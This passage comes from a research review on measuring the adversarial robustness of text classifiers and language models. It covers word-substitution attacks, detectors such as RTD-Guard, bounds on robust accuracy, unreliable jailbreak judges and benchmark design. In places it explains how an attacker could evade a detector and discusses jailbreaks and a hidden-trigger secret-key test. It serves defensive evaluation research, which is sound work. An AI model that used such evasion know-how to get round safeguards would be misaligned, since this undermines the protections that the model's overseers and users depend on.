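In one news item, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's answer changed from science and technology to world news. Hiding the tokens that ELECTRA flagged as suspicious restored the original answer, with 96% confidence. Hiding five tokens of an unaltered text usually changes little, because the tokens ELECTRA flags are mostly names and rare words that don't affect the label.

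The stricter version of TextFooler is a good test for detectors because people could hardly tell its texts from the originals. The table shows the share of adversarial texts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts. The perplexity detector flags texts to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
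| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 97.5% |
| AG News | Stricter TextFooler | 31.4% | 100% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 43.9% | 98.5% |
| IMDB | Stricter TextFooler | 24.6% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8% | 99.1% |
| Yelp | Stricter TextFooler | 13.9% | 100% |

On Yelp, perplexity detected the stricter attack barely more often than it raised false alarms, while RTD-Guard detected it nearly every time. A program can therefore detect replacements that seem natural enough to people.

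A false alarm rate of 10% would be a serious burden in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 messages are adversarial and the detector catches 98 of them, it also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could add its score to the search and keep only replacements that ELECTRA scores as normal. Nobody tested how many replacements would remain.

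Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for a different sign of an attack. They hide the most important words one at a time and measure how far the vector for the whole text moves. It moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones. A small network trained on these movements told the two apart with 84% to 97% accuracy in most tests, but only 75.5% for BERT-ATTACK on one of the IMDB classifiers. On every dataset, BERT-ATTACK was the hardest of the three attacks to detect, perhaps because its replacements fit the context.

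The detector did not always generalize from one attack to another. After training on typing errors, it scored an F1 of 94.3 on new examples of typing errors and 64.9 on BERT-ATTACK. RTD-Guard avoids this problem because it needs no adversarial examples for training, but it needs a version of ELECTRA for each language.

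## Why robustness is harder to measure in text than in images

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which no allowed alteration causes an error. For $n$ texts, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i) \,\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y_i$ the correct label of text $x_i$, and $S(x_i)$ its perturbation set, which includes the unaltered text. The term in brackets counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

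The condition has to hold for every altered text, so one counterexample breaks it. If an attack finds none, one may still exist, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on $R$. A certificate proves that the condition holds for a text, so certified accuracy is a lower bound.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 60 of those 90. At most 30 reviews could be robust, so $R$ is at most 30%. If a certificate proves that 20 of those 30 are robust, $R$ is between 20% and 30%.

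Now suppose readers check the 60 altered reviews and decide that 30 of them no longer deserve their original label. The classifier was right to change its answer on those 30, so they are not errors, and the upper bound rises to 60%. In general, if accuracy on unaltered text is $c$, the attack changes the answer on a share $s$ of all texts, and a share $v$ of those changes is valid, then

$$R \le c - v s.$$

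Invalid examples weaken the evidence from attacks but not a robustness certificate, because a proof that covers every text on a list also covers the valid ones.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reverse the same two bounds because they measure the largest change in output that an allowed alteration can cause. An attack gives a lower bound on that change, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

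Schwinn and colleagues think that such measurements have become less reliable as researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models. So do Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first circulated in 2025. Both papers are mainly about generative models, and especially about prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards. Combined with what is known about word substitution, their case has five premises:

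1. Text has no agreed measure of a small change.
2. A small edit can change the correct label.
3. Attacks have to search through combinations of words, so a failed attack proves little.
4. The checks that exposed faulty evaluations of image classifiers don't carry over well.
5. Free-form answers have no fixed label to count.

Some of these apply to text classifiers and some only to generative models.

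### The standard test for images

The usual comparison is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts a model as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four.

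In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also restrict which defences can enter. The model must have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They explain that defences breaking these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with proven guarantees.

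An ordinary network on this leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00% under attack. Since $R$ can't be negative, this upper bound is its exact value. The fixed test also lets researchers compare results from different years. The best entry from 2019 scores 59.5%, the best from 2020 scores 65.9%, and the best from 2023 scores 71.1%.

The current top score is 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in this test, the newest of them from 2024, so progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. In the 41 cases where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, the robust model was on average 7.9 points less accurate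 on unaltered pictures.

### What counts as a small change

In the image test, one number limits the attacker. A word-substitution attack has several limits: how many words may change, how many substitutes each word has, how similar the old and new words must be, and how similar the whole texts must be. Researchers have set these limits differently, and some attacks set no limit on the share of words changed.

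The limits set on attacks can change which one looks stronger. In its developers' tests on a BERT classifier for AG News, the masked-model attack did slightly better than TextFooler, but it did clearly worse when Li and colleagues ran both attacks under the same limits.

This premise holds for classifiers, but researchers can fix the problem by agreeing on limits. The problem is harder to fix for generative models. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers almost always let attackers give these models any input, because any input might cause a bad answer. The distance from an original text then doesn't matter.

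The second problem is that even one changed word can change the correct label, so agreeing on limits would not solve it. TextFooler, for example, replaced one word to turn "hardly memorable" into "just memorable". In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the official label to about 72% of altered texts. If the same share of the 60 changed answers in the worked example were valid, the upper bound would be 47% instead of 30%.

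The proportion depends heavily on what researchers ask readers. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), people checked texts from three kinds of attack and judged only 20.0% to 31.5% valid. But they also rejected texts whose meaning had changed and whose label had not, so these figures are too low to use as $v$ in the formula.

Stricter filtering still leaves uncertainty, because it also rejects some genuine adversarial examples, which puts the upper bound further above the true value.

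Generative models can be easier to assess than classifiers in this respect. If an answer is harmful whatever the question was, nobody needs to check that the altered question kept its label. Rando and colleagues discuss this as a possible objection to their own view, but reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent-looking questions, so it is still hard to show that a model never outputs it.

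### Why a failed search proves little

A 20-word text with ten options for each word has $10^{20}$ versions. A program that tested a million versions per second would need about three million years to try them all.

Images have far more permitted versions than texts do, so the number of versions can't fully explain why robustness is harder to measure in text. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the permitted range, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ pictures. Image attacks still work because they follow the gradient in small steps, and the loss changes fairly smoothly along the way. In text, a word has to change all at once, and the gradient at the old word poorly predicts the loss at the new one.

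When texts are short and few edits are permitted, researchers can measure how much an attack misses by testing every permitted combination of edits. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) does this and calls the result exhaustive accuracy, which is $R$ itself for that perturbation set. One model had 68.1% accuracy under HotFlip but 55.1% in the exhaustive test, so the HotFlip figure overstated its robustness by 13 points. Huang and colleagues had found a much larger gap with typing errors. Such tests are possible only on a small scale. For AG News, the 2020 experiments allowed at most two edits of each type and confined them to the first 30 or 35 characters.

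Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy $R$, so it is least informative when a defence appears to succeed. If an attack leaves an undefended BERT with 6% accuracy, $R$ must be between 0% and 6%. If a defended model keeps 45%, the defence may have worked, or the search may have missed many errors.

Automatic attacks on generative models often fail even when the models are undefended. Schwinn and colleagues note that these attacks usually succeed on well under 100% of attempts and that people still find failures the attacks miss. They conclude that current automatic tests overestimate robustness.

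### Checks for a broken evaluation

Researchers who study image classifiers learned to check their own evaluations. One way is to give the attack more computing time, which should make it more successful. Another is to remove the limit on the perturbation. The attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, either the attack is broken or the defence is hiding information that the attack needs.

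According to Schwinn and colleagues, the second check doesn't work for chatbots, because even unrestricted automatic attacks often fail against them. Such a failure could mean that the model is hard to attack or that the search is weak, and the check doesn't show which.

An attack with no limit on how many words it changes should always succeed against a text classifier if it can use any word in the vocabulary. Unless the classifier gives every input the same label, some text with a different predicted label exists, and the attacker could copy it. But many attacks can only choose from a list of synonyms. Such an attack can't produce a different review even if it changes every word, so a defence may withstand it without any fault in the evaluation. To check an evaluation with an unlimited attack, a researcher has to remove the synonym list as well as the limit on changed words.

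The first check carries over to text better. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on language-model classifiers succeeded more often when the attacker used more computation.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a text classifier can seem robust just because its probabilities are too extreme, so its confidence also needs to be checked. Suppose its scores for "negative" and "positive" are 2 and 0, and deleting a certain word lowers the first score to 1. The probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so an attacker can tell that the word matters. If a developer multiplies all scores by 20, the two probabilities differ from 1 by less than a hundred-millionth, and single-precision arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. With no measurable difference between words, TextFooler would have no basis for choosing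 which to replace first.

Multiplying the scores makes the attack worse but doesn't change which score is highest, so the classifier gives every text the same label as before and $R$ stays the same. The remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature, here 20, before computing the probabilities. Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as a routine part of testing, since training can produce this overconfidence by accident.

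RobustBench's entry rules can also serve as a check on text defences. FreeLB++ follows them because it changes only the training and leaves an ordinary classifier. Defences that average over random versions of a text, such as SAFER and RanMASK, break the rule against randomness. They would qualify only through the exception for proven guarantees, and should then be judged by their certified accuracy rather than their accuracy under a particular attack.

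### Answers without a fixed label

The fifth premise doesn't apply to classifiers. If the correct label is "spam" and the model outputs "not spam", anyone can count the error. The same is true of a large language model that has to choose from a list of classes, so whether the premise applies depends on the task rather than the type of model.

When the output is free-form text, someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three language models caught between 6% and 65% of the answers people had marked as harmful. The same answers could therefore make an attack look about ten times as successful with one judge as with another.

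*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds the opposite error, in which judges count harmless answers as successful attacks. Using 6,642 human labels, it concludes that several widely used judges do little better than chance on answers produced under attack. False successes become more likely as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack that collects 500 answers per question will appear to succeed on more than 99% of questions, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts.

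The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This does the same job as the factor $v$ in the worked example. But it doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. For a fixed set of answers, the full correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

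where recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. If a judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.06 reports a rate of 5%, the true rate is 75%. Correcting for precision alone would lower the estimate to 4.5% and make it worse.

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers compare attacks that get one attempt per question with attacks that get many. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, which nobody would do in medicine. For a fair comparison, they say, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must do so accurately. Both conditions make equal sense for classifiers. The success rates of TextFooler and the genetic attack were not comparable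 until Morris and colleagues ran the two searches under the same rules.

### Objections to the comparison with images

Pixel norms are also a poor measure of what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated that about 10% of all altered test pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on them. The network fails on about 26% of pictures under attack. If nearly all the invalid pictures are among these failures, a third or more of the failures may not be real errors. That share is no better than the share of invalid texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Attacks on a highly robust network probably have to make changes that people notice too.

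A small norm ball also leaves out many changes that don't affect the label. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three networks trained to resist small pixel changes classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Such training still helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Results also depend on the choice of norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image models under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

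This objection shows that the first two premises exaggerate the difference between images and text. The pixel norm's advantage is that everyone uses the same one. An imperfect limit is enough for comparing models if it stays fixed, but it can't show how safe a model would be in use.

Researchers also overrated many defences for images. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave more accurate results than almost all of the original evaluations. Schwinn and colleagues mention more than 50 published defences that later attacks broke. Even AutoAttack can miss errors. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse model an accuracy of 75.28%, which would rank it first, but Croce and colleagues rank it second, at 73.10%. Croce and colleagues try to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a later attack designed for MeanSparse probably found more errors.

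Image tests were unreliable at first, and researchers arrived at the present rules only after years of failed defences. This history is a good reason to expect that tests for text classifiers can improve too. It doesn't make existing results for text more reliable, because few text defences have been tested against attacks designed specifically to break them. According to the RobustBench website, such attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

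A third objection is that a fixed list of synonyms makes the problem exact, because $S(x)$ is then a definite set of texts and $R$ is a definite number, as it is for a norm ball. The two bounds can also be very close, and they were less than a point apart for the convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained on interval bounds. This is the best answer to the claim that robustness in text can't be measured. It works for any classifier that researchers can certify well, but so far these have mostly been small networks, and the result applies only to attacks that use only substitutions from the list.

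Attacks on word vectors avoid searching through combinations by following the gradient. Schwinn and colleagues report that some researchers consider them unrealistic, since they need access to the model's internals and are mostly useful as a development tool. These attacks also don't bound $R$ for real text. Suppose a region of vectors contains all permitted substitutes, and a vector attack leaves 40% accuracy. The true accuracy over the whole region is at most 40%, and accuracy on real text is at least as high as this true value, so it could be 30% or 60%. To get a lower bound for text, researchers must prove that no point in the region causes an error, as interval methods do. An upper bound requires an attack that produces text a user could type.

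### Fixed budgets and shared benchmarks

Li and colleagues made the first serious attempt at a common test for defences against word substitution. They allowed up to 50 substitutes per word, because larger lists hardly made the attacks more successful, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text. Attackers could change at most 30% of the words in AG News items, which average 44 words, and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item.

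The limits on words, substitutes and similarity define the perturbation set, so changing them changes $R$. The limit on queries only ends the search early, which leaves $R$ unchanged but can loosen the upper bound. Li and colleagues dropped the genetic and particle swarm attacks partly because they did badly under this limit, although the genetic search had found slightly more adversarial examples than TextFooler when it had enough queries. Their results are therefore best read as robustness against an attacker with limited resources, which is useful for a service that can block users who send thousands of near-identical messages. The similarity threshold of 0.84 is well below the 0.98 at which readers in the study by Morris and colleagues agreed that the meaning had survived.

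Chen and colleagues proposed a wider test in 2023 that covers eight kinds of change: typing errors, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words that fit the context, different word endings, rearranged sentences and irrelevant additions. Their program makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of change. It then reports the average accuracy over all versions and the worst-case accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the classifier gets every version right.

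Average and worst-case accuracy can be very different. In one test of RoBERTa, accuracy on unaltered text was 95.3%. At the lowest degree of change, average accuracy was 90.1%, but the classifier got every version right for only 35.5% of the texts. Those versions were made with fixed rules that ignored the model. When the program instead used the model's confidence to choose which words to alter, average accuracy fell to 71.7%, but worst-case accuracy rose to 66.3%. The second attack probably kept altering the same few words, so its versions were too similar to cause errors on as many texts. Accuracy against ordinary typing errors is closer to the average, while $R$ is a worst case, so a report that gives only one of them can mislead.

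Chen and colleagues also combine the results for different degrees of change into one score, starting with the most heavily altered texts:

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the accuracy at degree $t$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest changes make up half of the score, which suits the idea that lightly altered texts are more often valid. For high-risk uses, they advise a smaller $\beta$ to give heavily altered texts more weight, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ gives them less.

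In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended the comparison to six datasets and attacked the full test sets, whereas others often used small samples. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger, which mixes typing errors with word substitutions. The table shows accuracy for BERT on four of the datasets. The last column is for their own defence, which trains the classifier at a high temperature.

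| Task | Unaltered text | TextFooler | TextBugger | TextFooler, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| Sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | 85.6% | 3.9% | 22.8% | 38.1% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 84.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 42.5% |
| Whether one science sentence follows from another | 92.8% | 44.5% | 32.2% | 54.5% |

TextFooler is the stronger attack on the first three tasks and TextBugger on the fourth, so a benchmark that used only one of them would overstate robustness on some tasks. Wang and Lin average the loss of accuracy over the two attacks. AutoAttack's method gives a tighter bound because it counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Text benchmarks could adopt this method without extra computation.

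The gains in the last column also need the confidence check. During training, the defence divides the scores by a temperature of about 10, so the network learns to produce much larger scores. If it then classifies without that division, its probabilities will be too extreme, the problem Raina and colleagues described. Wang and Lin used the attacks' default settings, so part of the improvement may come from these extreme probabilities disrupting the attacks' search. Raina and colleagues also report real gains from training at a high temperature, so a test with rescaled scores is needed to separate the two effects.

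Text benchmarks also go out of date. Wang and Lin say the two main software packages contain only attacks from before 2021. They left out generative models because Llama-3-8B and another small model did worse than BERT-type classifiers on unaltered text. GPT-5 classified disguised mathematics problems well, so that reason may no longer apply to stronger models.

For generative models, researchers mostly propose simplifying the task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, a set of requests for which judges make fewer mistakes, and a second set of difficult cases for testing the judges. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Success is then easy to recognise because the model either reveals the key or doesn't. A successful attack is also known to exist, so a search that finds none has missed it. The same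 researchers also want public leaderboards and models that stay available in a fixed version, because earlier results can't be repeated when companies change their models without notice, as they often do.

Rando and colleagues also recommend small, precisely defined problems for scientific work. They accept loosely defined attacks as evidence of practical security problems, but ask researchers to state whether a paper is meant to advance the science or to demonstrate such a problem. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that the main risk of simple problems is that a good score can give a false sense of security. For example, some image defences that did well against small pixel changes failed against simple colour changes.
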